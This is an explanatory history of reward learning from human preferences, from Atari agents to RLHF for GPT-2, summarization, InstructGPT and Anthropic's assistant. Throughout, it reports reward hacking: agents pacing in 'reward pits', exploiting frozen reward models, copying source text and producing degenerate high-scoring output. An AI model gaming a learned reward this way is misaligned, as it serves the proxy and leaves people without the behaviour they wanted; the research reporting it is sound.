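| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest, even the agent with the true score fell far short of the expert, so the learned reward can't be the main reason for the gap. But in Seaquest, the agent with the learned reward scored far less than the one with the true score. It never learned to bring the submarine up for air, because the penalty for the end of a game was small and staying underwater left more time for shooting.

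The imitation loss applied throughout training, so the demonstrations affected more than the agent's starting point. When the team phased the loss out, scores dropped in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They rose in Enduro, where the expert played badly and the loss had been holding the agent back. A reviewer of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* had asked what happens when poor demonstrations pull the policy in the wrong direction. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) go further and blame the imitation loss for scores that often fell far below the demonstrator's despite thousands of comparisons. That can't be the whole explanation, because algorithms without demonstrations also scored far below the expert in Montezuma's Revenge and Qbert. The best earlier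 deep reinforcement learning results that Hester and colleagues list for such algorithms were about 3,700 and 19,200 in those two games.

The extra labels from step 4 mattered most in Private Eye. They gave the reward model examples of successful play that the agent could not yet produce. Without them, the agent trained on comparisons did considerably worse than one that only imitated the expert.

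The choice of learning algorithm also affects exploration. In Enduro, with synthetic labels and no demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues' agents scored about 1,600, while Christiano and colleagues' agents had scored 0. When the game's score is available, there are alternatives to imitation. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* starts each episode from a chosen point in a recording, which requires a simulator that can restart from that point. Go-Explore, the algorithm in *First return, then explore* (2020), returns to promising situations it has already reached and explores from there. It far exceeded the human record of 1.2 million points in Montezuma's Revenge.

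### Reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues saw reason to expect that human annotators would have an advantage over the program in games that are hard to explore, as they had in Enduro in 2017. The annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, but their preferences created what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behavior.

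Suppose, for example, that an annotator prefers clips in which the character walks toward a door, and the reward model learns to give 1 for each step toward it and 0 for each step away. An agent that paces back and forth in front of the door gets a reward of 1 on every other step. With a discount factor of 0.99, these rewards total about 50. Going through the door ends them, so the agent benefits from doing so only if the discounted rewards on the other side add up to more.

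Human labels led to clearly worse results than synthetic ones in Montezuma's Revenge, Breakout and Pong, and to better results only in BeamRider. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Breakout and Pong, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from letting the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes. Tests with synthetic errors suggest that these did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

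*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) suggests one reason why people have trouble with this kind of guidance. In one experiment, online workers rated a virtual dog's steps from −50 to 50 as it walked to a goal. In the final round, every dog took the same mediocre route. Workers whose dog had behaved badly until then gave its first step an average of +9.8, while workers whose dog had taken the mediocre route all along gave the same step an average of −18.3. People praise improvement and stop once the learner has improved, but a reward model that has learned from the praise keeps rewarding the same step. The workers rated single steps, so the result may not fully apply to comparisons of clips.

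### New agents on frozen reward models

For the freezing experiment, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best full-schedule run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with online feedback in any of the nine games, even though it had a fully trained reward model from its first step. A changing reward model was therefore not much of a handicap in itself.

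In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. The paper plots one run for each game, and in each the reward predicted by the model rises steeply while the game score collapses. The agents had found behavior that earned high predicted reward but a low game score.

The timing of the learned rewards is part of the explanation. Reward models trained on synthetic labels generally matched the game score well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps. A slightly early reward does no harm if the agent goes on to score the point, but an agent can exploit the error by repeating the part of the move that earns the learned reward and never finishing the move.

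The original agents had trained with the same reward models without ending up this way, because online feedback corrects such errors as they appear. The team saw signs of this process in the online runs, where the score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. They write that they "only found persistent reward hacking when the preference feedback was frozen." (Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behavior that the designers didn't want.)

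In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research agenda, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used this result to argue for online feedback. Without it, they wrote, a reward model would have to be accurate about situations the agent has never visited, so that it could steer the policy toward the good ones and away from the bad ones. They added that the method's greatest weakness may be the uncertainty over whether better reward models can stop such exploits in practice.

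### When a frozen reward model is good enough

The frozen models in this experiment had learned from skilled play as well as early attempts, and severe failures occurred in only three of the nine games. Later experiments help explain when such failures occur.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained new agents on frozen reward models for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of synthetic labels and kept the number of labels the same. Longer training improved the first agent but made the new agents worse. With the longest training, almost all the labeled clips showed good running, so the reward model's training data included little of the transition from bad running to good, which a new agent has to go through.

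In a small grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that new agents trained on a single reward network often did very badly, and that training them on the average of five networks eliminated these failures. Networks tend to give some unfamiliar situations far too high a reward, and averaging reduces these errors. Ibarz and colleagues had used a single network because they found that an ensemble slowed training and did not help to choose clips. An ensemble might have made their frozen models more robust, but McKinney and colleagues caution that the failures in Atari may have other causes.

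Frozen rewards can also work well. Brown and colleagues ranked recordings of play from worst to best, trained a reward model on the ranking, and then trained an agent on that model without further feedback. On several Atari games and simulated robot tasks, the agent often scored more than twice as much as the best recording. For the robots, the recordings came from successive stages of another agent's training, so they included the range of skill that was missing from McKinney's worst case. *OPRIDE* (2026) learns entirely from stored recordings, without new play. With comparisons from 15 people, it outperformed the other methods in its tests on five Atari games.

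The length of training matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses comparisons to correct a human-written reward function. New policies trained on the corrected, frozen rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control. But in the blood sugar task, performance declined when training ran much longer than it had during the correction.

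The Atari experiments don't show how a frozen reward model trained on human labels would perform, because the frozen models were trained on synthetic labels, which agree with the game's score by construction. Each experiment also had only three runs from which to choose the best reward model.

More importantly for language models, the training did not include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy. The imitation loss could not replace it because it applied only to situations in the recordings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested such penalties in simulated control tasks with flawed rewards. In some tasks, a penalty on changes in the policy's actions was hard to tune, because one strong enough to prevent reward hacking could also prevent much improvement. A penalty on changes in how often the policy visits each situation achieved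 higher true reward in every task. The difference matters in an environment with its own dynamics, where a small change in actions can lead the agent to entirely new situations.

Starting from an imitator of human behavior became standard for language models, whose first responses are usually sensible enough to compare. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had already used this approach before 2018, first learning to predict 30 million moves by expert players. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the version for language models as raising a learned reward while staying close to a reference model, which is normally the imitator. The KL penalty that keeps the policy close to this reference applies to every response the policy produces in training, including responses to prompts for which no human example exists.

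## 2019: The method applied to GPT-2

Until 2019, most research on learned rewards used simulated games and robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had introduced earlier that year. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on the Atari studies. The team gave the model four tasks: continuing a passage of fiction in a positive tone, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and summarizing Reddit posts.

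### Why the researchers moved to language

Ziegler and colleagues expected that people would usually need language to give an AI system a complex goal. An agent that can talk could also help people judge it by explaining what it has done. Pretrained language models had recently become good enough to adapt to many tasks, and the scoring formulas for text were poor substitutes for human judgment. One of them, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one.

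The project also had a safety motive. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes it as a step toward "machines talking to humans" and toward two proposed ways of supervising AI systems whose work is hard to check. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to AI assistants. Both methods require AI systems that can use language, which an agent that only plays Pong cannot do.

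Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, later explained the longer plan in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), which defended the work against critics who thought it had done more harm than good. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI safe was to have people evaluate its actions by their expected consequences and to train it toward the actions they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble when consequences became too hard to evaluate, and he wanted researchers to work on remedies such as amplification. But before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to weren't interested in these deeper problems because they thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical. The remedies relied on such judgments too, so a basic version of this training had to work first.

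The plan included language almost from the start. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype using LSTMs, an older type of neural network for text, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano then hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018. Geoffrey Irving, who was more convinced than Christiano that language was the right domain, started a larger team in 2018, which completed its first project in 2019. In a 2023 interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Christiano called RLHF a natural step that other people would probably have taken anyway, and said the work had mostly made it happen sooner.

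The wish to train on human feedback may also have been one reason OpenAI built larger language models. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the founders of the AI company Anthropic, who include several former OpenAI researchers, one speaker says it was "the whole reason", because the existing models weren't smart enough. Another adds that the safety team also worked on scaling to forecast AI trends. The founders were speaking years later and still present safety and scaling as closely linked, but their recollections fit Christiano's account of the failed prototype.

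### A complete continuation as one episode

The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In the style tasks, the policy received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a collection of books and continued it with 24 more. In the summary tasks, it received up to 500 tokens of an article or post and wrote a summary of up to 75.

Labelers hired through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, saw four continuations of the same text and picked the best. Reading the prompt takes time, and a choice among four gives more information per reading than a choice between two. The team had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing policy's output.

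The reward model extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two items to four. If r(y₁) to r(y₄) are its scores for the four continuations, then

P(yᵢ picked as best) = exp(r(yᵢ)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)) + exp(r(y₃)) + exp(r(y₄))]

Four continuations with equal scores each have a 25% chance of being chosen, while one that scores 1 point higher than each of the other three has a 48% chance. The training works as it did in 2017.

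The reward model was itself a copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. It therefore started with GPT-2's knowledge of language, whereas the Atari reward model had to learn to interpret pixels from scratch. The team also tried using one network as both reward model and policy, but this failed because the amounts of training data were so unequal, with at most 60,000 human choices for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy.

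PPO then trained the policy on those 2 million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one continuation. The score arrived after the last token, and the discount factor was 1, so the score counted in full for every token. With the Atari value of 0.99, the first token of a 75-token summary would have received only about 48% of the credit. The endless Atari runs of 2017 needed a discount to keep the total reward finite, but each GPT-2 episode ended with its continuation.

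| | Atari games, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy at the start | Random moves | Fluent text |
| What determines the next situation | The move and the game | The policy's own token |
| What a person judges | A clip of 1.7 seconds from a longer game | A complete continuation |
| Options per question | 2 | 4 |
| Learned reward | One for each step | One for each continuation |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 1 |
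| Experience per run | 50 million steps | 2 million episodes, or 48 to 150 million tokens |
| Human choices per task | 5,500 | 5,000 to 60,000 in the main runs |

The amount of experience is similar, but the problem is much easier in several ways. There is no ball or opponent, so only the text the policy writes changes its situation, and its first attempts are already good enough for people to compare. People see the entire episode, so the reward model doesn't have to infer an episode's value from judgments of its parts. Credit assignment is still necessary, but over only 24 to 75 tokens.

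A small part of the reward was written by hand. Labelers saw passages that ended at a natural break, so the software gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without such a break near its end.

### The KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues did not train the policy on the reward model's score alone. For a prompt x and a continuation y, the reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

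where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives the continuation, and ρ(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference. If training has made a continuation 100 times as probable as it was, the policy pays 4.6β each time it produces it. Averaged over the policy's own output, the cost is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. This quantity is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise.

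The log probability of a continuation is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so software can calculate the penalty one token at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual implementation, which applies the penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score only at the end.

The penalty had three purposes. It acted as an entropy bonus, like the one that kept the Atari policies exploring, because the penalty grew when the policy concentrated on a few continuations and made them far more probable than they were under the reference model. It also kept the policy from moving too far from the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were valid. In the style tasks, it also helped define the task, because labelers judged only how positive or descriptive a passage was, and the penalty had to keep the passage coherent and on topic.

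To show what happens without the penalty, the team trained a policy to maximize the score from a sentiment classifier, a program that estimates how positive a text is. The policy produced the same string of words, which included "easily easily easily", for three different prompts. The classifier gave such output an average score equivalent to a 99.97% chance of being positive. A plain entropy bonus made the output more varied, but it was still gibberish. The penalty prevents this because it favors text to which the reference model assigns a high probability, rather than variety of any kind.

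KL divergence with natural logarithms is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Runs with the same β sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference model, so in some experiments the software adjusted β by up to 2% per update to reach a chosen divergence. The target was 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. Over 24 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

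### The best possible policy under the penalty

For a fixed reward model, a short formula gives the policy that maximizes the penalized reward. Take one prompt, and write π(y) and ρ(y) for the probabilities of response y. Training tries to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / ρ(y)]

where the sums run over all possible responses and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1.

Suppose we move a tiny amount of probability, ε, from response A to response B. The average score changes by ε [r(B) − r(A)]. The penalty changes by

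ε β (log [π(B) / ρ(B)] − log [π(A) / ρ(A)])

At the best policy no such move can bring a gain, so the two changes must be equal for every pair of responses. It follows that r(y) − β log [π(y) / ρ(y)] has the same value, c, for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = ρ(y) exp((r(y) − c) / β)

Since c is the same for all responses, its only effect is to make the probabilities add up to 1. The result is therefore

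π(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) exp(r(y) / β) over all responses. In other words, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward / β) and then rescales. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reaches the same result with the standard calculus method for constrained problems and notes that the formula was already familiar from earlier work in reinforcement learning.

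An example with only three possible responses and β equal to 1 shows how the formula works.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The average reward rises from 0.40 to 1.55. The KL divergence is about 0.68 nats, so the reward after the penalty is 0.87. A policy that always gave response C would earn a reward of 3 but incur a penalty of log 20, also about 3. Its reward after the penalty would be almost zero, less than the reference model's 0.40. Doubling β to 2 lowers the optimal policy's probability of giving C to 0.17, and halving β to 0.5 raises it to 0.89.

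In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(reward / β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the updated belief. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They stress that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration, so it is a separate problem from reward hacking. They concede that someone who wants a summary may care only about the best one, but a range of answers can also indicate the model's uncertainty, and the single most probable output is often poor.

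They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, because it leads to collapse without the penalty, and some methods that train a model toward a target distribution without reinforcement learning get comparable results. Their argument is strongest as an account of the goal of training. They acknowledge that it offers little help in choosing settings such as β. It also does not explain why reward tends to rise in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

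No such shortcut was available for an Atari game. The formula assumes that the policy can give every complete episode any probability, which is true of text because the policy chooses every token, but not of a game with chance events. If a coin toss decides whether an episode earns 3 or 0, the formula raises the probability of heads, which the policy can't control. Even in a game without chance, the natural reference would be random play, and reweighting random episodes of Montezuma's Revenge is useless because almost none of them reaches the key.

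The formula describes the best policy, but it can't be applied directly to a language model because there are too many possible responses to list. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one way to approximate the best policy, by sampling responses and updating step by step. Ziegler and colleagues estimated how well the best policy would score by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(reward / β). This was practical only at small KL divergences. In the three-response example, a hundred draws would include about five of response C, but the continuations typical of a policy 10 nats away might appear only once in tens of thousands of draws from the reference model.

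They made the comparison on a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, using the sentiment classifier as the reward. After 2 million episodes, the number in their main experiments, PPO was well short of the estimated best score for its KL divergence. More training closed most of the gap. For the summary tasks, β was 0.1 or 0.03, and the team scaled the reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's output. If one summary scores a standard deviation higher than another and β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the first summary's probability relative to the second by about 22,000. A policy trained for 2 million episodes may be very far from that optimum.

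The formula later became the basis of direct preference optimization. It also implies a limit on exploration, since a response with almost no probability under the reference model needs a very large reward to become likely.

### Style needed few labels

The team compared online feedback with offline data collection. In the offline version, people judged only continuations from the original model, and the team then froze the reward model while training the policy.

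In the online version, people labeled samples throughout training, but at a falling rate. After an initial set, three-quarters of the remaining labels came in the first half of training. The software retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from GPT-2 and using all the labels collected so far, and it paused the policy's training if the labelers fell behind. People were therefore still judging recent behavior, though the reward model changed less often than in the Atari studies.

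For the style tasks, 5,000 offline choices were enough. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's for 88% of excerpts in the positive task and 86% in the descriptive task. In 77% of cases, they also preferred the positive continuations to those of a model trained on the sentiment classifier, which had learned from product reviews.

Neither more feedback nor online collection made a visible difference. On the two tasks, the model trained on 5,000 offline choices won 48% and 47% of comparisons against models trained on 20,000, and 50% and 48% against models trained on 5,000 online choices. Each figure is based on 1,024 excerpts, each judged by three labelers, so these results are close to ties. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the tasks were easy for the reward model because language models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few examples.

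The starting policy probably helped too. Random play in Pong produces few winning shots, but GPT-2's ordinary continuations already include both cheerful and gloomy passages, so a reward model can learn the difference from the first samples.

In an experiment with synthetic labels, Ziegler and colleagues found that a learned reward sometimes sped up early training compared with the true one, as Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017. The explanation suggested then was that the learned reward arrives earlier, but that can't be right here because both rewards arrive at the end of the continuation.

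### Summaries needed more, and the model learned to copy

For summaries, the main model learned from 60,000 online choices. The table shows how often labelers preferred its summaries to various alternatives.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Model with 60,000 offline choices | 64% | 65% |
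| Model with 30,000 online choices | 40% | 62% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Online feedback beat offline feedback on both datasets. The paper reports the margin for Reddit posts as 71% in its introduction and 64% in its detailed results, without explaining the difference. By ROUGE, the online model was about 3 points better on news and barely better on Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues caution that the gap on news may be largely noise, because separate training runs vary a good deal and repeating them with human labelers is expensive. The comparison with 30,000 choices supports this caution, since doubling the data seemed to make the Reddit model worse. The advantage of online feedback is plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than in Pong.

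The last two rows of the table show a bigger problem: labelers strongly preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. It did choose what to copy, and usually skipped openings such as "hi" or "hello", though the original GPT-2 skipped them too.

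One advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they judged 26 and 29 of the main model's to be accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from the model trained to imitate human summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, but this doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied text to human summaries that the researchers considered both accurate and better. OpenAI concluded that labelers wanted to work fast, and that checking whether a summary was copied is quicker than checking whether it is good. The policy had learned what the labelers rewarded, which was not what the researchers wanted.

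The starting point also affected how the model summarized, as one would expect from a method that searches mainly near it. When the team first trained GPT-2 to imitate human summaries and then applied the same method with 60,000 choices, the model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news. It got the best ROUGE scores, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate, and labelers preferred the model that copied.

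### Why the team stopped collecting feedback online

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that online feedback was necessary for their best summaries, but that for practical reasons they planned to stop using it.

One difficulty with online training was the complexity of the software. Collecting labels, training the reward model and training the policy all had to run together, and a bug in any part could break the whole run. It was also hard to improve one part at a time. To debug an online run, the researchers often switched to offline training, fixed the problem and switched back.

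Label quality suffered most. The system typically needed an answer within about 30 minutes of producing a sample, which left little time to check the labelers' work. By the time Scale AI identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The company tested workers by mixing in questions with known answers, but these used text from the original GPT-2. As the policy changed, its output looked less like that text, so workers could in principle tell which questions were tests. The researchers often noticed a decline in quality only after a run had finished, and they believed that poor data was the main limit on their results. The judgments were difficult even for the researchers, two of whom picked the same option out of four only about 60% of the time. A researcher and a labeler agreed about 40% of the time.

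In one run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy trained toward whatever labelers liked least, while the KL penalty still kept its text natural. Because the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the policy soon produced nothing else. Labelers saw its output throughout training, but the researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had ended. They suggested giving every labeler a way to halt a run.

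As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues proposed batched feedback. People would judge a large set of samples from the original model. Researchers would train a reward model on these judgments, freeze it, and train the policy against it. People would then judge samples from the new policy, and the cycle would repeat. Each round could take as long as careful checking required, and researchers could work on the reward model separately. But people would see what the policy had learned only between runs, so nobody could correct an error in the reward model while the policy was learning to exploit it. Ziegler and colleagues cited earlier dialogue simulations in which batched and online training had performed about equally well.

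The team did not test batched feedback in these experiments. Because they had expected online feedback to be crucial, they collected the offline labels under the same time pressure as the online ones, so the comparison does not show how well a frozen reward model would do with carefully checked labels. They adopted the batched approach in their next study, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, in which a model trained on human feedback outperformed a supervised model nine times its size.

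## 2020 to 2022: Summaries and chat with a frozen reward model

The GPT-2 experiments did not show how well batched feedback would work if researchers had time to check the labels. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected feedback in batches and checked the labels throughout the project, and they got much better summaries. In 2022 OpenAI used nearly the same method for InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows general instructions. Anthropic trained a chat assistant in the same year and, in the last stage of the project, collected new comparisons in roughly weekly rounds.

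### Better summaries from batched labels

The task was to summarize a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues first trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate summaries that people had written of their own posts. These supervised models wrote the first summaries for people to compare. They were also the starting point for both the policy and the reward model, and the reference for the KL penalty.

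The team then followed the batched cycle proposed in 2019. Labelers compared two summaries at a time, and the team trained each reward model on all the labels so far. Later batches included summaries from the newly trained policies. The cycles were not very regular, and the researchers chose which models to sample from as they went. By the end they had collected 64,832 comparisons and trained four generations of reward models.

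The researchers no longer needed each answer within 30 minutes, so they could put more work into the labels. They hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour and discussed difficult cases with them in a shared chat room. Before seeing the post, each labeler wrote down what the summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. In one sample of pairs, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In 2019, labelers had agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other.

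The reinforcement learning was similar to that of the 2019 GPT-2 study, using PPO, a single score at the end of each summary and a discount factor of 1. It ran for a million episodes, half as many as in the earlier study.

Stiennon and colleagues also used a separate network for the value function, which estimates the final score from an unfinished summary. In 2019 the value function had shared a network with the policy. Its estimates are poor at the start of training, and the large corrections they need also altered the weights that produce the text, which could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. The separate network started as a copy of the reward model. In a direct comparison, the policy with a separate value network reached a clearly higher reward but used more memory.

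People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter model reached 70%, but part of its advantage came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write close to the length limit. OpenAI reports that controlling for length lowers the 70% to 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between this model and the supervised model of the same size.

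The copying problem of 2019 had mostly gone. By a measure based on pairs of consecutive words, 46% of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's text came from the post, compared with 49% for the supervised model it started from. The policy also summarized news articles well without training on any. Labelers gave its news summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for a model of the same size that was trained on news summaries and wrote much longer ones.

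### InstructGPT's one-step environment

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Labelers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts to train the supervised starting policy, then ranked responses to another 33,000 to train the reward model. The reinforcement learning used 31,000 more prompts, with no human labels.

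Each ranking covered four to nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one labeling task produced 6 to 36 comparisons. When the team shuffled all these pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass because each response appeared in several pairs. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together.

Ouyang and colleagues call their setup a "bandit environment" that presents a random customer prompt, receives one response, returns a score and ends the episode. Within the episode, however, the software treats each token as a separate action, with a KL penalty on each token and a value function, but no discounting.

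The training objective contains a symbol that is easy to misread. In the notation used for GPT-2, it is

average of { r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] } + γ × average of log π(pretraining text)

The first average is over prompts and the policy's responses, and the second is over samples of the ordinary text used to pretrain GPT-3. Here γ is the weight on predicting that text well, not a discount factor. Ouyang and colleagues set it to 27.8, and to 0 in a variant that omits the second average.

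They added the term because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in ordinary text reversed most of the decline. A larger KL penalty lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on the two tests the team used to compare the methods. One likely reason is that the penalty only compares the two models' behavior on the customers' prompts, while the tests use other kinds of text.

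Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of labelers, who had supplied no training data, favored InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not just learned the first group's quirks.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

Both OpenAI projects collected some comparisons of outputs from trained policies, but neither on a fixed schedule. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) made regular updates with new comparisons part of their design.

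Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models, which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two possible replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. In a separate task they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The data came in three stages:

- The first models had learned to behave as they would after reading examples of helpful dialogue. They produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.
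- In the second stage, a model usually wrote 16 replies and a reward model trained on the first-stage data picked the best one to show. This added 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness.
- In the third stage, crowdworkers talked to policies trained by reinforcement learning. For about five weeks, the team retrained the reward model on the new labels roughly once a week, trained new policies against it and put these into the conversations. This added 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness.

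Bai and colleagues call the third stage "iterated online" training. In this report's terms, it is batched feedback with short rounds, because people judged policies that had finished training, and their judgments affected only the next training run.

They refreshed the reward model because reward models become less reliable as replies improve. When both replies in a pair had high scores, the reward model was less accurate at predicting which one people would choose. This was partly because such replies are close in quality, but the earlier data also contained few excellent replies to learn from, and a better policy writes more of them.

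Crowdworkers judged the refreshed models to be significantly better, and the new data contained many more high-quality replies, as scored by the reward model. The crowdworkers preferred the final assistant to professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues doubt that this would hold for real-world tasks. They also caution that the crowdworkers probably got better during the project, which makes the gain from refreshing harder to isolate. To address this and other confounders, they ran another comparison with the amount of data and the other settings held fixed, and they present the result as strengthening their conclusion.

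| | Summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic's assistant (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest policy | 6.7 billion parameters | 175 billion | 52 billion |
| Its reward model | 6.7 billion parameters | 6 billion | 52 billion |
| What a person judges | Two summaries | Four to nine responses | Two replies at each turn |
| Data for the reward model | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | About 162,000 comparisons |
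| Models that wrote the text | Supervised models and successive policies | Mostly supervised models, some trained policies | Early models, then policies refreshed about weekly |

### How much training a reward model can take

Stiennon and colleagues tested how optimizing a policy too strongly against a frozen reward model affects its summaries. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the coefficient β of the KL penalty, and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with the human-written references. As the penalty got weaker, the summaries first improved and then got worse, while the reward model continued to predict improvement. Eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

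The most extreme examples come from a policy about 250 nats from the reference model, while the final 1.3- and 6.7-billion-parameter policies were 18 and 14 nats from their references. Its summary of a post about taking up gymnastics at 28 begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a distracted employee contain much the same phrases, including the misspelling. The summaries still give a rough idea of each post.

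Bai and colleagues looked for the same effect without collecting new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. The two models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The method can miss errors that both halves of the data share, such as a bias toward long answers, so it gives a lower bound on the problem.

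Measuring the effect precisely takes a large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on these labels. The researchers then trained policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

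The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve for reinforcement learning fits

gold score = d (α − β log d)

where the starting policy scores 0. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient. Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives the peak:

d at the peak = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold score there = β × exp(α/β − 1)

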